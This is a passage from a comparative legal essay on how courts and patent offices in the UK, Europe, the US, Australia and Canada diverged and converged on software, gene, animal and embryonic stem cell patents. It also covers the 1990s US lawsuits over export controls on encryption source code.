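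An early decision on another application suggests that the filter leaves room for disagreement. FLIR, a maker of marine sensors, had applied to patent an on-screen dial that shows only the relevant segment of a gauge, such as the angles near the current wind direction, with a built-in delay to stop the display from flickering between segments. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) recounts that the examiner removed nearly every feature of the gauge as mere presentation of information, but a hearing officer restored most of them. The officer reasoned that the choice of segment depended on real sensor readings and that the delay reduced distraction for the person steering the boat. An earlier EPO decision on driver distraction supported treating that effect as technical. The officer excluded only a smooth visual transition and details about the centre of the dial.

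The hearing officer disagreed with an examiner who was applying the same new test, and returned the case without deciding whether the invention was obvious. It therefore seems premature for Lewis Silkin to present the decision as proof that the new test can produce materially different results from *Aerotel*.

The Emotional Perception application, which had led to a change in British law, went back to a hearing officer, who refused it again. World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* reported on 2 October that the officer insisted the reasoning followed the Supreme Court, while the company's counsel complained of "archaic thinking". Earlier in the year, Bruce Dearling, the attorney who drafted the application, had suspected that the office was bringing *Aerotel* back by another route. In IP Fridays' *Non-technical features for assessing inventive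 step*, he did not rule out asking a court to review the office's conduct.

### The United States: exceptions made by judges

Section 101 of the American patent statute allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. It has no list of exclusions like the one in Article 52, but judges have added exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas.

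In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method of converting numbers from one binary format into another. The method had no substantial use except on a digital computer, so a patent would in practice have covered the mathematics. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the court ruled five to four that a process for curing rubber, in which a computer kept recalculating when to open the mould, was eligible for a patent. The equation was well known, but the claim as a whole covered a way of making rubber goods. The song server produces no physical goods and its formula is the whole invention, so it would probably have failed in either year.

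In *State Street* (1998), the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals, upheld a patent on software for managing a group of mutual funds. The judges considered a calculated share price a "useful, concrete and tangible result". Software that produces the title of a song would also have passed this test, since a title is no less concrete than a share price. American law was then much more generous than European law, and applications for patents on business methods surged.

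The Supreme Court then tightened the law. In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) all nine justices voted against a patent on hedging the risk of changes in energy prices, which they considered an abstract idea, although a majority declined to rule out business methods altogether. *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) concerned a computer that acted as a go-between in financial trades, so that neither party had to trust the other to pay. The court used two steps from an earlier case on a medical test:

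1. Decide whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea (or to a law of nature or natural phenomenon).
2. If so, look for an "inventive concept" in the remaining elements that makes the claim significantly more than a patent on the idea.

The patents in *Alice* were invalid because using a third party to settle trades was an old idea and an ordinary computer added nothing inventive. The song server would most likely fail too, because good record-shop assistants already recommend what people with similar taste have enjoyed, and the server, memory and phones are generic. In 2015 the Federal Circuit applied *Alice* to reject a patent on tailoring web pages to what a site knew about its visitors.

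The patents in *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025) covered using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes local television stations should show. The Federal Circuit held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable unless the patent discloses an improvement to the machine learning itself. The court did not count repeated training as an improvement, because all machine learning works that way.

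The US patent office was moving in the other direction. In August 2025 it reminded examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only if it was more likely than not to be ineligible. In September a panel including the office's new director, John Squires, reversed an eligibility rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins*, an application covering a way to train a model on new tasks so that it keeps its ability to do old ones. The panel considered this an improvement in how the model worked, and warned against using section 101 to reject claims that should be judged under the rules on novelty, obviousness and clear description. The office made the decision precedential in November, so it binds examiners and the office's own appeal judges. It does not bind the courts, which can still invalidate a patent that the office has granted.

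Congress has considered going further. Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in May 2025, after versions from 2022 and 2023 had lapsed. It would replace the judge-made exceptions with a short list in the statute. The list would include business and cultural processes, unless nobody could practically carry them out without a machine. The song server might well fall outside the list, since a person could not practically compare millions of listening histories by hand.

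### Australia: three votes against three

Australian patent law still defines an invention by reference to the Statute of Monopolies, an English statute of 1624. Britain stopped using the statute for this purpose in 1977, when it adopted the European list. In Australia, an invention must be a "manner of manufacture". In 1959 the High Court read that phrase broadly, to cover an artificially created state of affairs with economic value, but judges still had to decide how it applied to software.

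Aristocrat, a maker of gambling machines, claimed patent protection for an electronic machine with familiar hardware and a new bonus game. A trial judge ruled in its favor in 2020, but the Full Federal Court, which hears appeals, reversed the decision in 2021. The majority asked whether a computer-implemented invention was an advance in computer technology, and found that the new bonus game was not. A new way to choose songs would also fail this test.

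Six High Court judges heard the appeal and split three to three in August 2022. All six disapproved of the lower court majority's test, but they could not agree on a replacement. Three considered the claim a new game on an old machine and would have refused it. The other three distinguished between merely manipulating an abstract idea on a computer and using a computer to implement the idea in a way that produces an artificial state of affairs and a useful result. They put Aristocrat's machine in the second category. Under Australian law, a tie leaves the lower court's decision in place, so Aristocrat lost the appeal.

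The remaining claims went back to the original trial judge, who in 2024 considered himself bound to reject them. In September 2025 a differently composed Full Federal Court adopted the reasoning of the three High Court judges who had favoured Aristocrat, and accepted the claims. The result for the song server is now hard to predict. A recommendation is a useful result, but a judge could also see it as information produced by a computer merely manipulating an abstract idea. In 2020 the Full Court refused a patent on a closely similar system, which selected online advertisements for individual users.

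Australia had one statute and one final court, but still went years without a settled answer. A shared final court can end a disagreement only if a majority of its judges agree.

### What the shared treaty did

*Emotional Perception* came 19 years and about three months after *Aerotel*. The European split is one of those that end when one court adopts another's view, since the justices in *Emotional Perception* discuss the Enlarged Board's reasoning at length and accept it. The disagreement between the United States and Europe goes back to the early 1970s and continues.

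The shared text clearly helped. The British judges needed a reason to read the same article differently from the European Patent Office, and UKIPO's argument about disruption was not good enough. The US Supreme Court decided *Alice* under its own statute and precedents, so it had no reason to explain a difference from the European Patent Office and did not discuss European law.

But Britain and the EPO share more than a treaty. The EPO grants patents that take effect in Britain, and the same attorneys often appear before both the EPO and the British patent office, so the disagreement caused constant inconvenience. From this one case, we cannot separate the effect of that inconvenience from the effect of the treaty. The Belgian and Italian courts that read the Berne clause on music boxes in opposite ways also shared a treaty, but it took a new one to resolve their disagreement.

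The United States and Europe also share a text, Article 27 of TRIPS, which requires members of the World Trade Organization to make patents available for inventions "in all fields of technology". It defines neither "invention" nor "technology", so each side can say that it complies. Detailed wording seems to matter more than the existence of a treaty. Article 10 of the same agreement, which names source code and object code, left much less to argue about.

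Britain's move towards the EPO also took it further from the United States. Under both *Alice* and *Aerotel*, the judge looks for what the inventor has added before deciding whether patents can cover the subject. The British justices rejected that order of reasoning as a misreading of the European Patent Convention, which does not bind American courts.

Alignment within Europe is incomplete and may not last. The Unified Patent Court, which has heard patent disputes for a group of EU countries since 2023, interprets the same convention. Corcoran notes that its Court of Appeal has yet to rule on software and that its standard for inventive step differs from the EPO's. The court could open a new split. IP Fridays reports that Singapore's patent office has consulted on whether to adopt the British approach. If adopted there, that approach would have spread purely as persuasive authority.

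### Do the outcomes differ less than the rules?

The song server would probably fare as follows:

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EPO, *Comvik* (2002) | Refusal | Programming a given formula is obvious |
| England, *Aerotel* (2006) | Refusal | The contribution is only a program |
| UK, *Emotional Perception* (2026) | Refusal | Only ordinary hardware survives the filter |
| US, *State Street* (1998) | Patent | A recommendation is a concrete result |
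| US, *Alice* (2014) | Refusal | Abstract idea on a generic computer |
| Australia, Full Federal Court (2021) | Refusal | No advance in computer technology |
| Australia, Full Federal Court (2025) | Unclear | Depends on what counts as implementing an idea |

Within Europe, outcomes seem to have converged long before the rules did. According to Mathys & Squire's *After Emotional Perception* (2026), the UK Supreme Court expected little change in what was patentable, and nobody had shown it an example of an outcome that would change. The firm compared past UKIPO decisions under *Aerotel* with the EPO's case law and found much the same pattern. UKIPO had accepted a radar system that tracked aircraft and a system that used laser scans to warn of hazards on building sites, but had refused Google's method of analysing visits to shops. The EPO generally treats recommendation engines as non-technical.

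This is suggestive, but the firm chose its examples by hand and was comparing different inventions. In its own list, UKIPO mostly accepted Landmark Graphics' geological models in 2018 but refused a later one in 2023, so *Aerotel* did not produce a clear pattern even within one office. NIPC Law, written by a barrister, takes the opposite view that many past cases would probably have come out differently, including one in which the author was involved. A reader's comment under Corcoran suggests a possible example, a 2007 case about a gambling system that needed fewer processing and transmission steps per bet. The English judge accepted that these advantages could be technical but disregarded them because they came from a business method. They might pass the filter in the new test.

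A better method is to follow one invention through several offices. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (De Rassenfosse, Griffiths, Jaffe and Webster, 2021) does this with applications that one major patent office granted and another refused. It examines whether such differences arose because one office had a lower standard or because an office misapplied its own, and estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of the patents at each office fell below that office's own standard. But the study covers all technologies together, so its result cannot show how often offices reach different decisions on software applications. Refusals can also depend on novelty or obviousness as much as on eligibility.

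The Emotional Perception application is one example of an invention treated differently in different countries. UKIPO has refused it twice, under two different tests, and the European version was also likely to fail, according to another reader's comment under Corcoran. The US patent office granted Mashtraxx a patent on the same training method in 2021, seven years after *Alice*. An American court might well invalidate that patent if someone sued, but for now the company has a patent in the United States and none in Britain. The case fits the view in EIP's *No Country for New Laws*, written after the Court of Appeal's 2024 ruling, that Britain's hurdle was close to the EPO's and considerably higher than the American one.

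Outcomes can also change while the courts' test stays the same. Economists at the US patent office estimated in 2020 that *Alice* had raised the likelihood of an initial eligibility rejection by 31 per cent in the technologies it affected most. After the office gave examiners new guidance in 2019, the likelihood fell by 25 per cent within a year, although neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had changed the test.

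If Congress passes the Restoration Act, the American eligibility rule will look much more like the European one, with eligibility easy to satisfy and obviousness deciding most cases. But the results could diverge further. American examiners do not exclude non-technical features before assessing obviousness, so the song formula, which by assumption no programmer would have thought of, would count in full. The server that fails today in London, Munich and probably an American court could then be patented only in the United States.

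## Patents on living things and genes, 1980–2026

Unlike patents on song servers, patents on animals, human genes and cells from embryos have drawn moral opposition since 1980. Moral disagreement might be why countries still differ about them, and we can test this because patent offices and courts in several countries had to judge the same few inventions.

### A bacterium that breaks down oil

In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty applied for a patent on a bacterium that his employer, General Electric, hoped to use on oil spills. He had found a way to put several plasmids (small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome) into one cell, and each plasmid let the cell digest a different component of crude oil. The examiner allowed claims to the method of making the bacteria and to a floating material, such as straw, carrying the bacteria, but refused the claims to the bacteria themselves.

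In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Chakrabarty's genetically engineered bacterium could be patented. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that section 101 covers "any" new and useful manufacture or composition of matter, and that a 1952 committee report had read this as "anything under the sun that is made by man". He distinguished products of nature from things people make, whether or not they are alive. The court had refused a patent on a mixture of natural soil bacteria in 1948 because each species kept its natural function, whereas Chakrabarty's bacterium could do something that no natural one could.

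The government's main argument was that Congress had passed special acts for new plant varieties in 1930 and 1970, which would have been pointless if section 101 already covered living things. Burger replied that the acts dealt with narrower problems. One was that a new rose may differ from an old one only in colour or perfume, which a patent applicant could hardly describe in writing. Justice William Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress had chosen to protect only some living things, since the 1970 act expressly excluded bacteria.

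The court also heard warnings, some from Nobel laureates, that genetic research could spread disease or threaten the human race. Burger doubted that refusing patents would stop the research, and held that judges were "without competence" to weigh such dangers. Both the majority and the dissenters thought Congress should decide. Until it did, the majority would allow patents on living things and the dissenters would refuse them.

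### The Harvard mouse

In the early 1980s two Harvard researchers, Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart, inserted an oncogene, a gene that promotes cancer, into mouse embryos. The mice and their offspring developed tumours unusually often, which made them useful for testing drugs and suspected carcinogens. Harvard sought to patent both the method and the animals, and its claims covered all non-human mammals.

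The US patent office granted the patent in April 1988, the first on an animal anywhere in the world. The US patent statute has no morality clause, so after *Chakrabarty* the examiner had no legal reason to consider whether patenting a mouse with cancer was right.

Examiners in Munich did have to consider morality, because Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to morality or "ordre public" (roughly, public policy). They first refused the application on other grounds, but in 1990 a Board of Appeal sent it back and told them to weigh the animals' suffering and the environmental risks against the invention's usefulness to mankind. They did so and granted the patent in 1992.

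The EPO's *T 0315/03 (Transgenic animals/HARVARD)* (2004) lists the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection and a German political party among the opponents. By the time a board decided their case, the EPO had a specific rule for genetically modified animals. It bars a patent if the modification is likely to make the animals suffer without any substantial medical benefit to people or animals. The board reduced this to three questions: whether suffering is likely, whether a medical benefit is likely, and whether the animals that suffer are the ones that produce the benefit. Harvard's claims to rodents in general failed on the third. According to xepc.eu's *CLR I B 2.2.2.A Difference from test under Rule 28(d) EPC*, a digest of EPO case law, suffering was likely across the whole group but a medical benefit was not. The claims to mice survived, but Harvard had filed in June 1985, so less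 than a year of the 20-year term remained.

Weighing suffering against benefit can lead the board to refuse a patent. Mathys & Squire (2021) describe a case about a medicine made from rabbit skin. The board refused the patent because other medicines did the same job with less suffering, even though rabbit skin might be the only way to make this one. In a later case about animals containing human cells, Mondaq reports, the board limited this balancing to genetically modified animals and ruled it out where an invention offends human dignity, so no benefit can outweigh that objection.

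Canada was the last to decide. Its patent office objected to the mouse claims in 1993 and refused them in 1995, though it allowed the process claims. A trial judge upheld the refusal, but the Federal Court of Appeal overturned it. In December 2002, the Supreme Court of Canada restored the refusal by five votes to four in *Harvard College v. Canada (Commissioner of Patents)*, holding that a higher life form is neither a "manufacture" nor a "composition of matter". The fertilised egg carrying the oncogene remained patentable. Naiberg and Roy's *Harvard Oncomouse Unpatentable* recounts that Justice Michel Bastarache, for the majority, insisted that the question was what the existing act allowed, not what ought to be patentable. Justice Ian Binnie, dissenting, thought that countries with comparable patent statutes should try to reach similar results, as far as their own laws allowed.

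### Wording or morality?

The United States and Europe differ largely because European patent law contains a morality clause that US law lacks. After European examiners applied the clause, Harvard had a patent in both places, though the European one was narrower.

Differences in wording do not explain Canada's decision. Its statute, which The Harvard Crimson (2002) traced to 1869, uses the same two phrases as section 101, but the two countries' supreme courts read them in opposite ways. The Canadian majority also did not claim to be making a moral judgement. Only the EPO openly made one, and it granted the patent.

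The two supreme courts disagreed mostly about how to treat an unforeseen invention until the legislature addresses it, the same question that had divided the American justices in 1980. Bastarache's answer was close to Brennan's. Each court decided by a single vote, so the split would not have happened if one judge in Ottawa had voted the other way.

Moral unease may still have influenced the Canadian majority. Canada already allowed patents on microorganisms, and nothing in the phrase "composition of matter" separates a bacterium from a mouse. The official report of the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment lists animal-welfare and environmental groups among the interveners, including Zoocheck Canada and the Sierra Club. A judge who felt that a mouse was different would have had good reason to leave the matter to Parliament. This is a guess about motives, though, and the dissenters reached the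 opposite conclusion from the same statute in the same political climate.

Parliament has not changed the definition in 24 years, although an advisory committee had favoured patents on non-human higher life forms. The Canadian rule still differs from the American one, but outcomes in Canada soon moved closer to American ones. In 2004 the Canadian court held, again by five to four, that a farmer who grew canola containing Monsanto's patented genes and cells had infringed the patent, even though Monsanto could not have patented the plant itself.

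Internationally, TRIPS settled Chakrabarty's question and left Harvard's open. Article 27 lets members refuse patents on plants and animals but not on microorganisms.

### The breast cancer genes

A gene is a stretch of a very long DNA molecule. Isolated DNA is that stretch after someone has separated it from the rest, with the same sequence of chemical letters (nucleotides) that it had in the body. Complementary DNA, or cDNA, is shorter because it contains only the parts of the gene that carry instructions for a protein. When a cell makes a protein, it copies the gene into RNA and cuts out the other parts, and laboratory workers can make cDNA from this edited RNA. The BRCA1 gene has about 80,000 letters, and its cDNA has about 5,500.

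The American company Myriad Genetics worked out the location and sequence of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain mutations in these genes raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from 12 or 13 per cent to between 50 and 80 per cent. Myriad patented the isolated genes, their cDNA and any piece of BRCA1 at least 15 letters long. Nobody can test a gene without isolating it, so the patents let Myriad stop others from testing. Myriad wrote to a University of Pennsylvania laboratory that was testing patients, and the laboratory stopped.

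In June 2013, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that isolated DNA is a product of nature, in a judgment that WIPO reproduces. Myriad, the patent holder, had argued that cutting the gene free breaks chemical bonds and so creates a new molecule. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that the patent claims were about the information in the gene, not its chemistry. If the molecule were the invention, a competitor could avoid the patent by leaving one extra pair of DNA letters attached. Cell biologists had put great effort into finding the gene, but that effort did not make it patentable.

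The court held that cDNA can be patented, except for pieces so short that they match natural DNA. The challengers had objected that nature dictates the sequence of cDNA. Thomas conceded that this might be so, but wrote that a technician who makes cDNA "unquestionably creates something new".

Australian judges at first disagreed with the American ruling. Yvonne D'Arcy, who had had breast cancer, challenged Myriad's claims to nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) carrying particular BRCA1 mutations. In September 2014, fifteen months after that ruling, five judges of the Full Federal Court unanimously rejected her challenge. They considered an isolated gene different enough from the gene in a cell to be an artificially created state of affairs. LabOnline's *Full Court confirms isolated DNA is patentable in Australia* notes that they included cDNA in this finding.

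In *D'Arcy v Myriad Genetics Inc* (2015), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia reversed that decision. Four of them wrote jointly that the substance of the claims was information, which is "discerned" rather than made. They also feared that the patent would deter people from using any method of isolating the gene, because a laboratory could not know whether it was infringing until it had found the mutation. They thought the legislature should decide whether to extend patents to a new class of thing with such wide effects.

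Gregg and O'Brien (2015) report in *D'Arcy v. Myriad Genetics Inc & Anor* that the majority extended this reasoning to cDNA. The High Court's disagreement with the US Supreme Court stems partly from how the patents were drafted. Myriad's American patents had separate claims to cDNA, while the Australian ones covered natural and synthetic molecules together, so the High Court had less reason to treat them separately. But the courts also disagreed on substance. If the invention is information, it matters little that a technician built the molecule carrying it, and the American justices had heard and rejected that argument. Spruson & Ferguson, an Australian patent firm, called the High Court's ruling potentially more far-reaching than the American one.

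European legislators had already decided whether isolated genes could be patented. The Biotechnology Directive of 1998 applies to EU members, and the European Patent Office (EPO) added its main provisions to its rules in 1999. Under Article 5, the human body and the "simple discovery" of a gene are not patentable. An isolated gene may be, even if its structure is identical to the natural one, provided the applicant discloses an industrial use. The EPO's boards upheld narrowed versions of Myriad's European BRCA1 patents in 2007 and 2008.

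| Authority | Isolated gene | cDNA |
|---|---|---|
| US patent office, before June 2013 | Patentable | Patentable |
| US Supreme Court, 2013 | Not patentable | Patentable, except very short pieces |
| Australian Full Federal Court, 2014 | Patentable | Patentable |
| Australian High Court, 2015 | Not patentable | Not patentable as Myriad claimed it |
| European directive, 1998 | Patentable with a disclosed use | Patentable with a disclosed use |

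The gene rulings brought courts in the United States and Australia closer together, but they also opened a split with Europe that has now lasted more than a decade. Before 2013, all three granted patents on isolated genes. Managing IP's *Australia* describes the Australian High Court as preferring American authority to its own expansive precedents. However, the four judges' central argument rests on Australian materials, so it is hard to tell how much American authority persuaded them and how much they reached a similar position independently.

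### Blood tests after *Mayo*

The US Supreme Court had already tightened the rules on patenting medical tests in *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), which introduced the two-step analysis it later used in *Alice*. Prometheus's patents covered giving a patient a thiopurine drug, measuring the levels of its breakdown products in the blood, and using set thresholds to judge whether the dose was too high or too low. The justices unanimously held that the link between those levels and the right dose was a law of nature, and that the remaining steps were routine.

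Most new diagnostic tests use standard equipment to look for a substance in the body newly found to indicate a disease. In 2019, in *Athena v. Mayo*, the Federal Circuit declined to reconsider a ruling against a patent on a test for a neurological disorder. Several of its judges said that the Supreme Court's *Mayo* decision bound them and asked Congress to step in, according to C4IP's *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group for stronger patents. One judge called the "bottom line for diagnostics patents" problematic.

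Courts in three countries have ruled on patents for the same invention. Researchers at Oxford discovered that a pregnant woman's blood contains DNA from the fetus, which lets doctors test for some genetic conditions without putting a needle into the womb. The Federal Circuit held the American patent invalid in 2015. The English High Court upheld the European one in 2017, and the Full Federal Court of Australia upheld the Australian one in 2021, despite *D'Arcy*. The Australian judges had some latitude because two of the High Court judges in *D'Arcy* had suggested that a procedure for detecting mutations might be patentable, according to a University of Melbourne summary (2015). Australia is stricter than the United States on cDNA but more generous on tests, so it makes little sense to rank the two countries from strict to lenient.

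The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would reverse both *Mayo* and much of the gene ruling. Crane (2026) notes in *PERA* that American courts have struck down kinds of diagnostic and gene claims that other countries protect. The bill would still exclude unmodified human genes, but an isolated gene would no longer count as unmodified. This is close to the European directive, and it would leave Australia as the only one of the three that doesn't allow patents on isolated genes.

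The full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the bill in July 2026. In a letter before the hearing, C4IP (2026) claimed there was mounting evidence that companies were abandoning promising diagnostics for lack of patents. Some senators worried about the bill's effect on healthcare costs, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*. *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the bill's main sponsor was open to changing it. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

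### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers in the 1990s had to destroy embryos a few days old to obtain them. The University of Wisconsin's patent foundation received an American patent on such cells in 1998 and another on human embryonic stem cells in 2001. The European Patent Office's Enlarged Board refused the foundation a patent on the same invention in November 2008, because at the filing date nobody could make the cells without destroying embryos.

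The Enlarged Board was applying an EPO rule that copies Article 6(2)(c) of the Biotechnology Directive, which bars patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". The directive does not define an embryo, but German law did. The neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle held a patent on immature nerve cells that he made from embryonic stem cells, in the hope of treating diseases such as Parkinson's. When Greenpeace challenged the patent, the German Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU which definition applied.

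In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V.* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that "embryo" must have one definition across the EU, because otherwise inventors would seek patents in the countries with the narrowest definition. The judges acknowledged that the definition was a very sensitive matter in many member states, but said they were answering only a legal question. They cited the directive's concern for human dignity and chose a wide definition, under which every human egg is an embryo from the moment it is fertilised. The exclusion from patenting covers research uses. It applies even if the embryos were destroyed long before and the patent does not mention their destruction, since otherwise a skilful drafter could avoid it.

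The definition also included parthenotes, which are unfertilised eggs that scientists have stimulated to divide with chemicals or electricity, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed it in 2014. An American company, International Stem Cell, had applied for British patents on cells from parthenotes, and the UKIPO refused them because of *Brüstle*. The English High Court then told the CJEU that a human parthenote lacks the father's DNA and stops developing after about five days. In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the CJEU explained that the written observations in *Brüstle* had led it to believe that a parthenote could become a human being. It kept the same moral principle but changed its ruling in light of the new scientific evidence. An unfertilised egg now counts as an embryo only if it has the "inherent capacity" to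 develop into a human being.

Brüstle kept part of his patent in 2012, when the German court accepted a version that excluded cells obtained by destroying embryos. Managing IP welcomed the ruling in *Good news for stem cell patents in German Brüstle ruling*.

Americans were at least as divided as Europeans about embryos, but they argued mostly about whether the federal government should pay for embryo research. Congress barred the patent office from patenting a "human organism", first through a spending act in 2004 and then permanently in 2011. The ban does not cover cell lines, and the United States and Europe still disagree about patents on cells from destroyed embryos.

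### Does moral disagreement make splits last?

A plausible explanation is that legislatures with strong views about embryos write exclusions into their statutes, which judges cannot reason their way out of, however persuasive a foreign ruling may be. Opponents of embryo destruction would also not be satisfied by a compromise over fees, like the two cents that composers and roll makers could agree on. Article 27 of TRIPS, the main treaty, lets members refuse patents when preventing an invention's commercial use is necessary to protect morality, so a country need not justify its refusal by what other countries have done.

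The cases give the idea only moderate support. The stem cell split fits it well, but the Canadian mouse case fits it less well, because the judges gave a different reason and Parliament's silence could reflect a lack of interest as easily as a moral deadlock. Splits also last without moral disagreement. Hardly anyone thinks a blood test is morally wrong, but the split over diagnostic patents has continued since *Mayo*, and the split over software patents is older still.

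Moral disagreement does not always prevent a common rule. EU members disagreed sharply about the Biotechnology Directive. The European Parliament voted down an earlier version in 1995, and the Netherlands asked the CJEU to annul the final one and lost in 2001. They now share one definition of an embryo because they share a statute and a final court. The directive helped by barring patents on a few specific things and, in Article 6(1), giving national authorities wide discretion over what else offends morality.

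The gene cases were also morally charged. Patients, doctors and campaigners brought the American case, and many of them objected to anyone owning a human gene. The American and Australian judges could agree that Myriad had discovered something rather than made it, without deciding whether such ownership was wrong. Judges in different countries seem able to agree on a morally divisive subject when they can rule on a narrower ground. European judges could not use that ground because legislation had ruled it out in 1998.

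Companies can tolerate the differences, which probably matters at least as much. Refusing a patent does not take the product off the market. Harvard could still supply its mice in Canada, though it could not stop others from breeding them, and its lawyer planned to seek patents there on the methods and cell cultures instead. Brüstle and International Stem Cell narrowed their claims. Myriad had years of private data on what rare mutations mean, and no patent ruling obliged it to share that data.

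A biotechnology company can therefore file different claims in each country and accept less protection in some of them. This costs money, but the company doesn't have to change its product for each country. The stem cell and mouse disputes involved both strong moral feelings and legal differences that companies could easily live with, so it is unclear from them how much each contributed to the delay. The diagnostics industry provides a partial check, because it objects to the legal difference and faces no moral opposition to blood tests. It has lobbied Congress for years without getting a statute, in part because its bill would also bring back patents on isolated genes.

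## Encryption: splits that governments bypassed, 1995–2026

Governments usually have more at stake in disputes about encryption than in a dispute over who gets a patent on a mouse, because national security or a criminal investigation is usually involved. A government can often change the rule or drop its demand before a final court decides, so three decades of litigation have produced few final answers.

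### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure and a secret number, the key, to turn a readable message into one that looks like noise. The recipient reverses the procedure with a key. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit (a one or a zero) in the key doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1992, a personal computer could try them all in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). A 56-bit key takes some 65,000 times longer, and a 128-bit key has far too many possible values to search this way. In end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them.

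After the Second World War, armies and governments were almost the only customers for encryption, and the United States put it on the munitions list with tanks and body armour. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. The government mainly wanted its eavesdropping service, the National Security Agency (NSA), to remain able to read foreign communications.

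By the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption too. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and building a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, so the export rules also weakened the encryption Americans could buy. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, since Whitfield Diffie had backed one of the lawsuits against the rules, but their account of the costs helps explain why the industry fought the rules so hard.

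### Three lawsuits about source code

In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contained the source code of several encryption programs. The department had no objection. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the munitions list. On Karn's remaining, constitutional claims, Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the code. But he found that the government was trying to stop foreign targets from hiding their messages, regardless of what ideas the code expressed.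 He therefore applied a lenient test from a case about burning draft cards, which upholds a rule if it serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Karn objected that foreigners could already download the same code. Richey refused to second-guess the President's foreign policy, and thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the printed code because Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use.

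Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that filled less than four printed pages. The government controlled the export of encryption programs but not of hash functions, which turn any input into a short value of fixed size, and Bernstein wanted to show that a hash function could be turned into an encryption program. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the code, a plain-English version of it, and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in February 1995, and a trial judge in California ruled for him three times.

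In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the trial judge. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that the licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that a speaker needed official permission before publishing. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, and this one lacked the usual safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on broad national security or foreign policy grounds, they had no deadline once an application reached the President, and no court could review a refusal.

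The government's best argument was that source code also makes a computer do something. Fletcher answered that "one drop" of function could not remove the protection given to speech, but she left open whether object code was also speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He considered encryption code a tool that most people want to use rather than discuss, and would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion, but he acknowledged the force of Nelson's view and suggested that the case might be appropriate for Supreme Court review.

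Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to teach students how computers work. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. According to a summary by the Internet Library, a trial judge ruled against Junger in July 1998, calling encryption source code "inherently functional" and rejecting the California judge's reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. The judges reasoned that source code, like a musical score, is a means of communication even though most of the public cannot read it. In their view, a program's function matters only when a court goes on to weigh the government's reasons for a restriction, and national security could still justify the restriction.

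According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the outcomes generally depended on whether a court saw code as expressive or functional. That fits *Bernstein* and the first ruling in *Junger*, but not *Karn*, where the judge was willing to treat the code as speech but still ruled for the government. The judges also disagreed about how closely to question a government that invokes national security.

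All these courts sat under one Supreme Court, so conditions for a higher court to end the disagreement could hardly have been better.

### The export rules of January 2000

The White House announced on 16 September 1999 that it would relax the rules. Two weeks later, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew its May opinion. Froomkin (1999) warned in *Statement on the Bernstein decision* that the opinion was no longer law, and gave 16 December as the date for the new argument. The larger panel never heard the case.

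On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to private customers nearly everywhere, usually after a technical review, and could sell retail products to foreign governments. The embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place. Programmers could post freely available source code without a review if they emailed the bureau the web address or a copy. Posting the code did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country.

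The lawsuits then ended one at a time. Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, explained that he let his case lapse because "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". This was the second time new rules had changed the course of his case. In late 1996 President Clinton had moved responsibility for civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because of that change, without deciding the constitutional question.

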